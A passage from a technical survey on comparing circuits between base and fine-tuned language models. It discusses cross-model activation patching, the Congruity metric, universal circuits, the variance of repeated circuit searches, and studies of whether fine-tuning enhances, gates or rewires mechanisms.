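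Faithfulness is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, so it can fall even when the circuit improves. Prakash and colleagues' 72-head circuit had 66% accuracy in Llama-7B, the same as the full model. In the fine-tuned Goat-7B, the circuit's accuracy rose to 73%, but the full model's was 82%, so faithfulness fell to 89%. Researchers should therefore report the raw scores as well as the ratio.

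High cross-faithfulness shows that the listed edges are enough to produce the behaviour in the descendant, but those edges may carry different information than they did before fine-tuning. In the elephant example, an edge could carry "elephant" as a label in one model and as a sum of attributes in the other, and both circuits could still answer correctly.

### Copying activations between models

Cross-model activation patching tests what a component writes. Ordinary patching moves an activation between two prompts in one model, while cross-model patching keeps the prompt the same and moves the activation between models. Prakash and colleagues introduced it to find out why some of Llama-7B's descendants were better at tracking the contents of boxes. The procedure has three steps:

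1. Run the descendant on a prompt and save the outputs of a chosen group of heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Compare the base model's accuracy with its usual accuracy and with the descendant's.

This is possible because the fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates, so the later parts of the base model can read the copied vector directly. Success isn't guaranteed, though, because, as Prakash and colleagues point out, the fine-tuned models could have encoded the same information in different directions or at a different scale.

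If the patch raises the base model's accuracy, the descendant's heads must write something useful that the base model's own heads don't, and the base model's later parts must be able to read it. How much this explains depends on which heads the researcher patches. In the box task, one group of heads writes the name of the correct object. Copying their outputs into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of its descendants, partly because the copied vectors already contain the answer. An earlier group passes on the correct object's position. Patching these heads also improved accuracy, which is more informative because Llama-7B still had to use the position to look up the object.

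A gain in accuracy does not show which component fine-tuning improved. A head's output depends on everything before it in the fine-tuned model, so a head with unchanged weights could produce a better output just because its input improved. To check, a researcher could copy only the head's weights into the base model, where the head would still get the base model's inputs. If accuracy still rose, at least part of the improvement would be in the head itself.

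A failed patch is harder to interpret. If accuracy does not change, the two models' heads may write the same thing, or the base model may not need those heads. If accuracy drops, the descendant may write in directions that the base model cannot read, or the patched heads may work only with other, unpatched heads. Researchers could test whether only the direction had changed by repeating the patch with an affine map, as with transferred probes.

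When both models already give the right answer, patching tests whether their parts are interchangeable. Suppose both models answer "mice" when asked what elephants are afraid of. The researcher first disables the chosen heads in the base model to confirm that the answer depends on them, then patches in the outputs of the fine-tuned model's corresponding heads. If the base model still gives the right answer, it can use those outputs.

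Activations should be patched in both directions. In the Scrabble example, the old readout doesn't use the new attribute "high-scoring", so patching the descendant's elephant activation into the base model would change nothing. But a new circuit in the descendant does use that attribute, so patching in the base model's activation would weaken that circuit's response.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

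All these methods compare parts in the same positions, so they could miss an algorithm that fine-tuning moved to other heads. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a test that requires neither matching parts nor a description of the algorithm. It is based on the principle that two descriptions of how a model works are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

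No one can list every possible implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, uses a sample. If a researcher knows a model's circuit for a task, changing the components outside it should produce a new model that still solves the task in the same way. To compare two models, each round of Congruity has four steps:

1. Alter the first model outside its circuit to make two variants, A and A′. Do the same to the second model to make B and B′.
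2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map predicts each one's activations from the other's.
4. Add 1 to a count, s, if A is at least as close to A′ as it is to B. Add another 1 if B is at least as close to B′ as it is to A.

After n rounds, the result is:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If both models use the same algorithm, A should be as likely to resemble B as to resemble A′. Each comparison then has an even chance of going either way, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If the algorithms differ, each variant should more closely resemble the other variant of its own model, which makes s equal to 2n and congruity 0. For example, if n is 10 and s is 17 out of a possible 20, congruity is 1 − |17/10 − 1|, or 0.3.

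Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task with known answers. The model has to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be turned into transformers. Four sort the list and then check it, and two detect duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

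Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and lower between different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity, which is useful when fine-tuning changes one step of an algorithm but not the others. However, a middling score is hard to interpret. In a later experiment, GPT-2's next-token prediction and part-of-speech labeling had a congruity of 0.48, although they are clearly different tasks.

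Sun and Toneva then studied the John and Mary task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. They made ten variants of each model and compared their activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families.

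These results fit the earlier studies, except that Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the heads that copy names may resemble each other in these models, but did not establish the cause. The two families also differ in architecture and training data, so some of the gap between them may not come from the algorithm they use for this task. The RASP experiment is better evidence on this point, because models with the same algorithm matched despite different architectures.

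Congruity depends on the researcher having found the right circuit. If the search missed an important head, altering that head could produce a variant with a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva's mathematical guarantees also assume that the two models' outputs differ by a limited amount and that a small change in a circuit causes a proportionally small change in the activations.

Neither experiment compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, and that comparison could be harder. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it may change the activations less than the alterations in step 1 do. A would then be about as close to B as to A′, and congruity would be high even if fine-tuning had changed an important step. Like Laakso and Cottrell's method, congruity is also unaffected by rotations, so the base model's probes could fail on the fine-tuned model even when the score is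 high.

### Building one circuit for both models

A single head or MLP block can carry many features at once. Crosscoders match individual features, but usually at a single layer, so they do not trace how one feature leads to another. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues) combines the two approaches in "universal circuits".

Thasarathan and colleagues extend the cross-layer transcoder to two models at once, so the circuits in both use a common set of features and don't need to be matched afterwards. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of several later ones. Researchers can follow the connections between latents and draw a circuit whose nodes are features.

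Universal circuits trained on pairs of large vision models were used to compare the features that each model used to recognise a class of image, such as rabbits. For each pair, a few hundred features typically appeared in both models' circuits. These shared features alone gave 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. Hundreds of other features were in the common dictionary but belonged to only one model's circuit.

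Unlike crosscoders, this distinguishes between whether both models represent a feature and whether both use it for a particular task. For example, a language model and its fine-tuned version might both have an elephant feature, while only the fine-tuned version uses it to calculate a Scrabble score.

Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model. This is stronger evidence than overlap, because the second model had to use what it received. But the 89–98% is relative to the full circuits, so it excludes anything those circuits failed to capture in the original models. These were also vision models, and a language model's circuit has to move information between words as well as between layers. The common dictionary may also have some of a crosscoder's problems, such as giving one concept two latents when the models use it in different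 contexts. Researchers could test for this by training a universal circuit on a language model and an exact copy, then on a descendant with one known change.

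## How much do circuits differ when the model has not changed?

Pandere and colleagues found a Jaccard overlap of 0.39 between the circuits of Qwen-2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned descendant. This result is hard to interpret without a control, which is the overlap between circuits found by repeated searches of a single version. If two searches of the same model produced circuits with an overlap of 0.4, a similar overlap between that model and its descendant would not be evidence that fine-tuning had changed the circuit. Several studies from 2026 measured the overlap between repeated searches in small models, and many of the overlaps were low.

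### Repeating the search

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports repeated circuit searches in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists random words and then repeats the first five, and the model should predict the word that followed them the first time. The researchers sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and added a control that sampled from all four. They generated three separate sets of prompts for each band and for the control, then searched for a circuit in each model on each set, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.

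The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits from the same condition and between circuits from different conditions.

| Model | Same condition, new prompts | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

For Pythia-1.4B, two searches on the same kind of words scored only 0.385, while a search on rare words and one on common words scored 0.366. The difference of 0.019 is the effect of word frequency, which is statistically reliable but tiny. Without the 0.385 for comparison, a researcher might conclude from the 0.366 that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

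The circuits also worked on prompts from other searches in the same condition, where their accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own prompts. Some edges appeared in only one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these edges to the ones common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the edges' own condition and by 73 points in the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. The added edges clearly improved accuracy, but the effect was not specific to rare or common words.

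One result in Pythia-1.4B fits this account less well. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rare words. The paper attributes this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found different circuits for the two rules.

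Part of the variation between searches comes from how a method scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient between the corrupted and clean prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays there, while the gradient is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × (4 + 0)/2, or 2. CEAP gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 0, or 4, which is the activation's actual effect if the output rises by 4 and then levels off.

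Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each. Across GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did and were about equally faithful. A better score can therefore remove some of the differences between circuits from the same model.

Repeated searches can also agree by chance. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, the ten highest-scoring groups of connections from repeated searches of one small model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but at one setting, random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. Chance overlap can be this high when there are few candidates. If two people each pick ten items at random from a list of 12, their picks share at least eight items and have an average overlap of about 0.72.

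### Almost separate circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that differed as much as possible. Their search learns which edges to keep. After finding one circuit, they run the search again with a penalty on every edge in that circuit. They also apply a strict test, in which they set everything outside the circuit to zero instead of replacing it with values from another prompt.

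On the John and Mary task, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Across nine tasks, the overlap between such pairs ranged from 4.1% to 11.0% for edges and from 49% to 93% for nodes.

Chen and colleagues describe the edge overlaps as close to chance, but the two John and Mary circuits share about twice as many edges as random sets of the same sizes would. Random sets drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would share about 46. The two circuits' nodes overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets, which would overlap this much because one circuit includes 68% of all nodes and the other 73%.

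These pairs are extreme because the search penalised overlap. Without the penalty, pairs of circuits from searches that differed only in random seed had edge overlaps of 18.5% to 26.4%. Those figures are a better control for comparing model versions, since researchers don't normally penalise overlap when making that comparison.

Even the order in which a method tests components can change the circuit it finds. ACDC normally tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled this order and changed nothing else, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

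### Prompts, methods and ties

A researcher can also get a different circuit by rephrasing the prompts. Wu and colleagues separately found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The prompts followed several templates, and their circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them. Averaging over all the templates would have hidden this split. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model may have no single circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. The overlaps alone don't show whether one group's circuits would work on the other group's prompts.

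Circuits vary more between prompts when they are made of smaller parts. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of nodes for each prompt, then kept the nodes that appeared for at least half of the prompts in a task. This common set typically covered 89% of each prompt's circuit when the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 4% when they were single neurons.

The stable circuits were not specific to their tasks, however. Across six tasks and five models, disabling a task's own heads and blocks lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which every task seems to need. Two versions of a model could therefore have very similar circuits at the level of heads and blocks even if fine-tuning had replaced the parts specific to the task.

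Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with another scoring method, relevance patching. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so a researcher who used one method on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model would learn little about fine-tuning.

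The rule for breaking ties can have an even larger effect. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares two models, one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Their lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped by 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the software ranked tied heads by number, so it tended to put the same low-numbered heads on both lists. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap of about 0.87 between the top heads of models trained from different seeds also depended on this numbering, so it may be unreliable too.

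### Why behaviour does not pick out one circuit

Better search methods cannot always identify a single correct circuit, because there may be several. Suppose a small network has three neurons that each turn on only when two inputs, x and y, are both 1. The network answers "yes" if at least two of the three neurons are on. Any two of these neurons are enough to give the right answer for every input, so the network has three two-neuron circuits that work equally well. Any two of these circuits share one of the three neurons they contain between them, an overlap of 0.33. A search for the smallest circuit would return one of the three, and which one could depend on the order in which it tests the neurons.

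This is an example of non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how Méloux and colleagues demonstrated it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. When they looked for circuits first and then interpreted them, they found several circuits that made no errors, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they proposed algorithms first and then looked for them in the network, they found several that fit the same network, as in the earlier example of a circuit that adds three numbers. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

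These were toy networks, so we can't infer from them how many explanations a language model allows. Chen and colleagues offer a counting argument for larger models. If each edge adds a fixed whole number from 0 to 100 to the score of the right answer, the total for ten edges has at most 1,001 possible values. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten edges from 20, so at least 185 of these choices must give the same total.

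The argument makes it plausible that different circuits have the same effect, but it does not prove that they reproduce the model's behaviour, because two sets of edges can match each other and both differ from the full model. Chen and colleagues assume in their proof that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. Matching on many prompts is also much harder than matching on one, because the number of possible combinations of outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts.

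### A noisy search or redundant mechanisms?

Two things could explain why repeated searches disagree. The model may have one mechanism that each search finds imperfectly, missing some edges and including some irrelevant ones. Or it may have several mechanisms that can each do the task, and each search may find a different one.

The Pythia results suggest a single mechanism for copying. Only 1–2% of the edges found in just one condition appeared in all three searches for that condition, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to every condition. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The heads that earlier accounts of this task identified as doing the copying were also concentrated in the part of the circuit common to all conditions. In patching experiments, replacing the activation at the last word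 with one from a prompt in another frequency band led these models to predict the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

But the same models also show signs of redundancy. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy on their own. The circuits needed other edges too, but not always the same ones, so there must be several ways to complete the computation. GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, are a known example of this.

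Chen and colleagues argue for the stronger claim that a model runs many distinct mechanisms for a task during normal operation. They searched for the John and Mary circuit 20 times without the overlap penalty. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20 circuits. They think noise can't explain this, because repeated searches for one mechanism should keep finding the same core edges.

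But noise could produce the same pattern. If each search independently found 90% of the edges in a true circuit, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of those edges would appear in all 20 results. If each found 80%, about 1% would. Counting the edges that appear in most of the searches, as the Pythia study did, would be more informative.

Another result from Chen and colleagues counts against fully independent mechanisms. When they disabled the 1,158 edges of the first John and Mary circuit, the rest of the model gave the right name only 46% of the time, about chance level. This left all but 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, so accuracy should have stayed high if the second circuit could do the task independently within the full model. Both circuits probably depend on some of the 96 edges they share.

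A circuit that works in isolation may get the right answer by a shortcut that the full model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues found a chain of three edges that was 87% accurate with everything else set to zero. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head, and from there to the output. The chain supplies the vectors that the head copies, but not the ones that determine where it attends, so the head should attend equally to every word. In the John and Mary sentence, John appears twice and Mary once. If the head lowers the score of each name it attends to, it would lower John's more, and the chain would choose Mary without identifying who is giving something to whom. This explanation would need testing.

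The criterion for success affects how many circuits pass. Chen and colleagues also used a method called edge pruning. With this method, the lowest overlap between two John and Mary circuits was 0.06 when circuits only had to predict the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter requirement ruled out many alternatives, which suggests that some of the apparent redundancy comes from using too weak a criterion.

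The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence so far best supports a common mechanism with some interchangeable routes. But they have different implications for fine-tuning. If the differences are mostly noise, better scoring and more searches should make the base and fine-tuned models' circuits look more alike. If the model has several routes, fine-tuning could make it rely more on one of them without creating anything new. A researcher could check this by testing the fine-tuned model's circuit in the base model to see whether that route already worked before fine-tuning.

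### A control for comparing versions

A comparison of a base model with its descendant should measure the variation within each version as well as the difference between them:

1. Search each version several times, drawing new prompts from the same templates for each search.
2. Use the same scoring method, cut-off and way of disabling edges throughout, and break ties at random.
3. Calculate the average overlap between circuits from the same version, and between circuits from different versions.
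4. Repeat the calculation with random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the same candidate edges.
5. Run each circuit on the prompts from the other searches, in both versions.

Suppose circuits from repeated searches overlap by an average of 0.45 in the base model and 0.43 in the descendant, while random sets overlap by 0.02. If circuits from different versions overlap by 0.42, fine-tuning has had little visible effect on which edges the search selects. If they overlap by 0.20, the circuits differ much more than variation between searches would explain, although they still overlap far more than random sets do.

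The number of searches limits how certain the result can be. One way to test the gap is to divide the circuits into two equal groups in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. With three circuits per version, there are only ten possible divisions, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1. With four, there are 35, and the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

If the same cut-off gives circuits of different sizes in the two versions, the researcher should also check whether the result holds when both circuits have the same number of edges.

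The tests in step 5 should keep only the edges on the list. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which includes edges that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, doing so raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A base model's circuit could therefore appear to work in a descendant because of connections outside the circuit.

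Faithfulness on single prompts can also mislead. If the gap between the right and wrong answers is 5.0 in the full model and 5.2 in the circuit, faithfulness is 1.04. If the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, the error is the same size but faithfulness is 3. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores tend to occur on prompts where the full model's effect is small. Dividing the average gap in the circuit by the average gap in the full model prevents a few such prompts from dominating the comparison.

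## Does fine-tuning keep the old circuit or build a new one?

When fine-tuning makes a model better at a task, it may have strengthened the circuit that already did the task or built another one. Researchers who have compared the two versions directly call a circuit enhanced if the same heads do the same jobs better, gated if the same heads contribute more or less strongly than before, and rewired if different heads or edges now perform the task. In most comparisons so far, the same heads remain important, while the edges between them change more. But the three terms overlap, and one team can call a pattern gating when another would call it a new circuit.

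### Tracking boxes in Llama-7B

The claim that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms comes from the study of box tracking by Prakash and colleagues. They divided Llama-7B's 72-head circuit into four groups, which work in sequence on a prompt that ends with "Box F contains the":

1. Structure readers, at the earlier mention of Box F, collect information from the phrase around it.
2. Position detectors, at the final mention of Box F, work out where in the list the right object is.
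3. Position transmitters carry this position to the last word.
4. Value fetchers use the position to attend to the right object and copy its name.

To test these roles, they patched in each group's output from a prompt with different boxes and objects. If the right object comes first in the original prompt and third in the other one, heads that carry a position should make the model name the third object in the original prompt, while heads that carry the object itself should make it name an object that appears only in the other prompt. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried the position. The role of the structure readers remained unclear.

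The same heads had the same effects in all three descendants, although the descendants' value fetchers retrieved the object better. This is much stronger evidence of a preserved mechanism than the transfer of the 72 heads alone. Cross-model patching then showed that the gain in the two arithmetic-tuned models came from better position information and better retrieval.

Prakash and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit, since they found 72 heads in the original model and 175 in each arithmetic-tuned model. They describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original, but only 54 of the original 72 heads reappear in the same group, so the Jaccard overlap is 54/(72 + 175 − 54), or 0.28. Part of the difference in size comes from the search, which could not return more than 90 heads for Llama-7B. Their method ranks heads but does not set a cut-off,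 so they started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each of the other two models, then removed redundant ones.

The reverse test suggests that the extra heads could already help Llama-7B track boxes before any fine-tuning. Llama-7B was 77% accurate with only Goat-7B's 175 heads active, compared with 66% with only its own 72 heads active. The improvement must therefore come from heads in Goat-7B's set.

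### Learning arithmetic in Pythia-1.4B

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose tasks that the base model did badly on. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of math problems, including addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples. Before training, the model solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and 16% of the sequences. After fine-tuning with a LoRA rank of 16, it solved 78% and 83%.

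They saved checkpoints during training and found a circuit at each one by keeping the 5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They then measured how much the circuit changed from one checkpoint to the next:

change rate = average of (items added or removed in one step ÷ items in the first circuit)

On three of the tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Edge changes were mostly in the middle layers and became less frequent as training went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by changing its edges.

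The change rate does not measure how much the first and last circuits have in common. An edge that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though the first and last circuits may both contain it.

Nodes also tend to look more stable than edges because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. Suppose a head has 20 edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces 19 of them. That counts as 38 edge changes (19 removed and 19 added) but no node changes. Repeated searches of one unchanged model would probably produce a similar imbalance. Wang and colleagues repeated their search on altered data, but they used the results to check that the circuits were stable, not as a baseline for the changes during training.

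Some indirect evidence suggests that the edge changes are more than noise. Wang and colleagues identified the five layers where edges changed most and trained the model again, with a LoRA rank of 32 in those layers and 8 elsewhere. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92%, compared with 82% when they picked the five layers at random. The edge changes therefore help locate the layers where extra trainable weights are most useful, but they don't establish which individual connections the new skill needs.

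### Why the two findings are compatible

Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tasks. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B already named the right object 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, so fine-tuning could improve a mechanism that already worked. Pythia-1.4B usually got its sums wrong. The circuits from before fine-tuning still had faithfulness scores above 77%, but a circuit can score well by reproducing a model's wrong answers.

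The studies also differed in how closely the test matched the training data. Pythia-1.4B was fine-tuned on the same kinds of problems that researchers then used to find its circuits. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic, but researchers examined only their box-tracking circuits. Fine-tuning may have rewired their arithmetic circuits while it improved box tracking.

The two studies measured different things, so their results could not have directly contradicted each other. Prakash and colleagues compared groups of heads but did not count changed edges. Wang and colleagues counted changed edges but did not run the original circuit in the fine-tuned model. Both sets of results would fit a circuit whose heads stay stable while its edges change.

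### Gated or rewired?

Pandere and colleagues compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models to decide between gating and rewiring. When a prompt names the wrong sport for Lionel Messi, for example, a model can answer from the prompt or from memory. Instruction tuning reduced the share of answers that followed the prompt from 68% to 26% in Llama-3.2-3B, from 65% to 22% in Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 87% to 37% in Gemma-3-4B. When a longer, more persuasive passage made the same false claim, the tuned models still followed it at least 88% of the time.

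The verdict depends on their thresholds for high overlap (above 0.6) and low overlap (below 0.3). If behaviour changed a lot and the two versions' most important heads had high overlap, they would call the circuit gated. Low overlap for both heads and edges would mean rewiring. Once a circuit was judged gated, edge overlap could only refine the verdict, to "strict gating" if it was high or "gating, rewired edges" if it was low. This rule counts stable nodes with shifting edges as gating, whereas Wang and colleagues describe that pattern as a new circuit.

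| Model | Heads | Top 10 edges | Top 50 edges | Top 1,000 edges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | Strict gating |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 | Gating, edges ambiguous |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Gating, edges ambiguous |

The verdicts use the top 50 edges. All three models would have qualified as strict gating with the top 10, and none with the top 1,000. Qwen's edge overlap falls furthest, but no model's overlap drops below 0.3 at any cut-off that Pandere and colleagues report. The cut-off therefore affects whether the edges count as preserved or ambiguous, but could not have made them count as rewired.

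Qwen only just passes the test for heads, which has a threshold of 0.6. Its score is the average overlap between the base and tuned models on two lists of ten heads, one for heads that favour the prompt's answer and one for heads that favour the remembered answer. The models share eight heads on one list and seven on the other, which gives (8/12 + 7/13)/2, or 0.603. With one fewer shared head on either list, Qwen would have failed. Ranking the heads differently gave a score of 0.82.

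Without repeated searches of each version, we can't tell how much of the difference between the base and tuned circuits comes from tuning.

The best evidence that the same kind of mechanism still operates comes from disabling heads. In each model, Pandere and colleagues disabled the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer. The share of answers that followed the prompt fell by 83 percentage points in the base version of Gemma and by 34 in the tuned version. The second drop looks much smaller, but the tuned version followed the prompt only 37% of the time to begin with. Relative to each version's starting rate, the drops are similar:

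| Model | Drop in base version | Drop in tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 95% | 92% |

Disabling five random heads from the same layers changed the rate by three percentage points or less on average. Pandere and colleagues also amplified heads and disabled the ones that favour memory. All 36 interventions, six in each of the six models, moved behaviour in the predicted direction.

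It is less clear that gating caused the change in behaviour. Pandere and colleagues give each head a score for its role:

score = (pull towards the prompt's answer − pull towards memory) ÷ (size of both pulls added together)

A head that only favours the prompt scores 1, and one that only favours memory scores −1. Instruction tuning moved the average score by less than 0.05 in every model, and only two or three heads per model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory, so the heads clearly kept their roles. But the score doesn't measure changes in strength. If a head's output doubled, its pull towards the prompt and its pull towards memory would both double, and the score would stay the same. Copying the tuned heads' outputs into the base model would better test whether those heads account for the tuned model's new scepticism.

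Pandere and colleagues infer that tools built on a base model, including probes and methods that steer or remove particular heads, should work on its instruction-tuned version, but they did not test this. Most of the important heads recur after tuning, which gives some support to removing the same heads. The results give much less support to reusing a probe, because a probe depends on the direction of a feature.

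### Similar edges, different results

Owusu and colleagues tested whether a circuit transfers. They used 100 multiple-choice questions about quantities and put an irrelevant number before each one, in a sentence about a slot machine. If the right answer was 27 days, the irrelevant number might be 15 or 49. They kept the top 5% of edges to find separate circuits for low and high numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each.

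These circuits allow a comparison missing from the other studies, between overlap within one model and overlap across versions. Within one model, the circuits for low and high numbers had a Jaccard overlap of 0.49 to 0.55, while circuits for the same kind of number had an overlap of 0.47 to 0.49 between the base and tuned versions. Instruction tuning therefore changed the list of edges only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one did. The two circuits within a model come from different prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure search noise alone. Repeated searches on one kind of prompt might agree more closely.

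The circuits overlapped by similar amounts but did not transfer equally well. Within a model, the circuit for low numbers worked almost as well on high numbers as the circuit for high numbers did, and vice versa. Between versions, transfer was often nearly as good for high numbers but much less reliable for low ones. Base Qwen's poor result with the tuned version's edges was on low numbers. Tuned Llama's faithfulness on low numbers also fell, from 0.408 with its own edges to 0.166 with the base version's, although its own circuit was already poor at that size.

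Instruction tuning must therefore have changed the importance of some edges that the low-number task relies on, even though it left about two-thirds of the list intact. Because a stable circuit doesn't guarantee that tools based on it will transfer, a developer who wanted to reduce the effect of irrelevant numbers by changing certain edges would have to check the tuned model separately.

### Training the same heads to do the opposite

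In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on John and Mary sentences, some with the right answers and some with wrong ones. Three groups of heads in the known circuit matter most here. Name movers copy the right name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. Negative name movers lower the right name's score.

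Training on the right answers greatly strengthened this circuit. The average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names was 3.55 in the original model. It rose to 6.32 after one pass over the training data and 26.83 after 100. Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification and trace it to three changes:

- Existing heads did their jobs more strongly.
- Other heads began doing the same jobs.
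- At least one backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

After fine-tuning, the original circuit still accounted for most of the gap that the full new circuit produced, about 81% after three passes and about 98% after 100. The negative name movers also became stronger, even though they reduce the score that training was meant to raise.

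Training on wrong answers had a very different effect. In one dataset, the sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the average gap fell from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. A name mover that had copied the right name now raised the repeated name's score and lowered the right name's. The negative name movers also reversed and began to suppress the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads now had almost no effect.

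After fine-tuning, the name movers and negative name movers are still important to the answer, but the rule has changed from "copy the name that appears once" to "copy the name that appears twice". A comparison of head lists would count these heads as preserved, so head overlap can be high even when the algorithm has changed. Calling such a circuit gated would leave out the change in algorithm, which is the most important one.

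In another dataset, the sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared before. After three passes, the model still answered a John and Mary prompt with "Mary", but the logit for "Mary" was barely higher than the one for "Elizabeth" (21.70 versus 21.40). Checking only the top answer would have missed that the name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name and that the S-inhibition heads now steered them away from both names.

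Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on the right answers. The heads returned to their original roles and performed them more strongly than before. The old mechanism may have survived in a suppressed form, or these heads may be the easiest to train for the task. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by scrambling the old heads' weights in a copy of the corrupted model before retraining it. If other heads then learned the task as quickly as the old heads had, the old mechanism would not explain the recovery.

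The study covers one small model. It found the same pattern of amplification, corruption and recovery on a second GPT-2 task, choosing a number greater than a given one.

### Three descendants of one model

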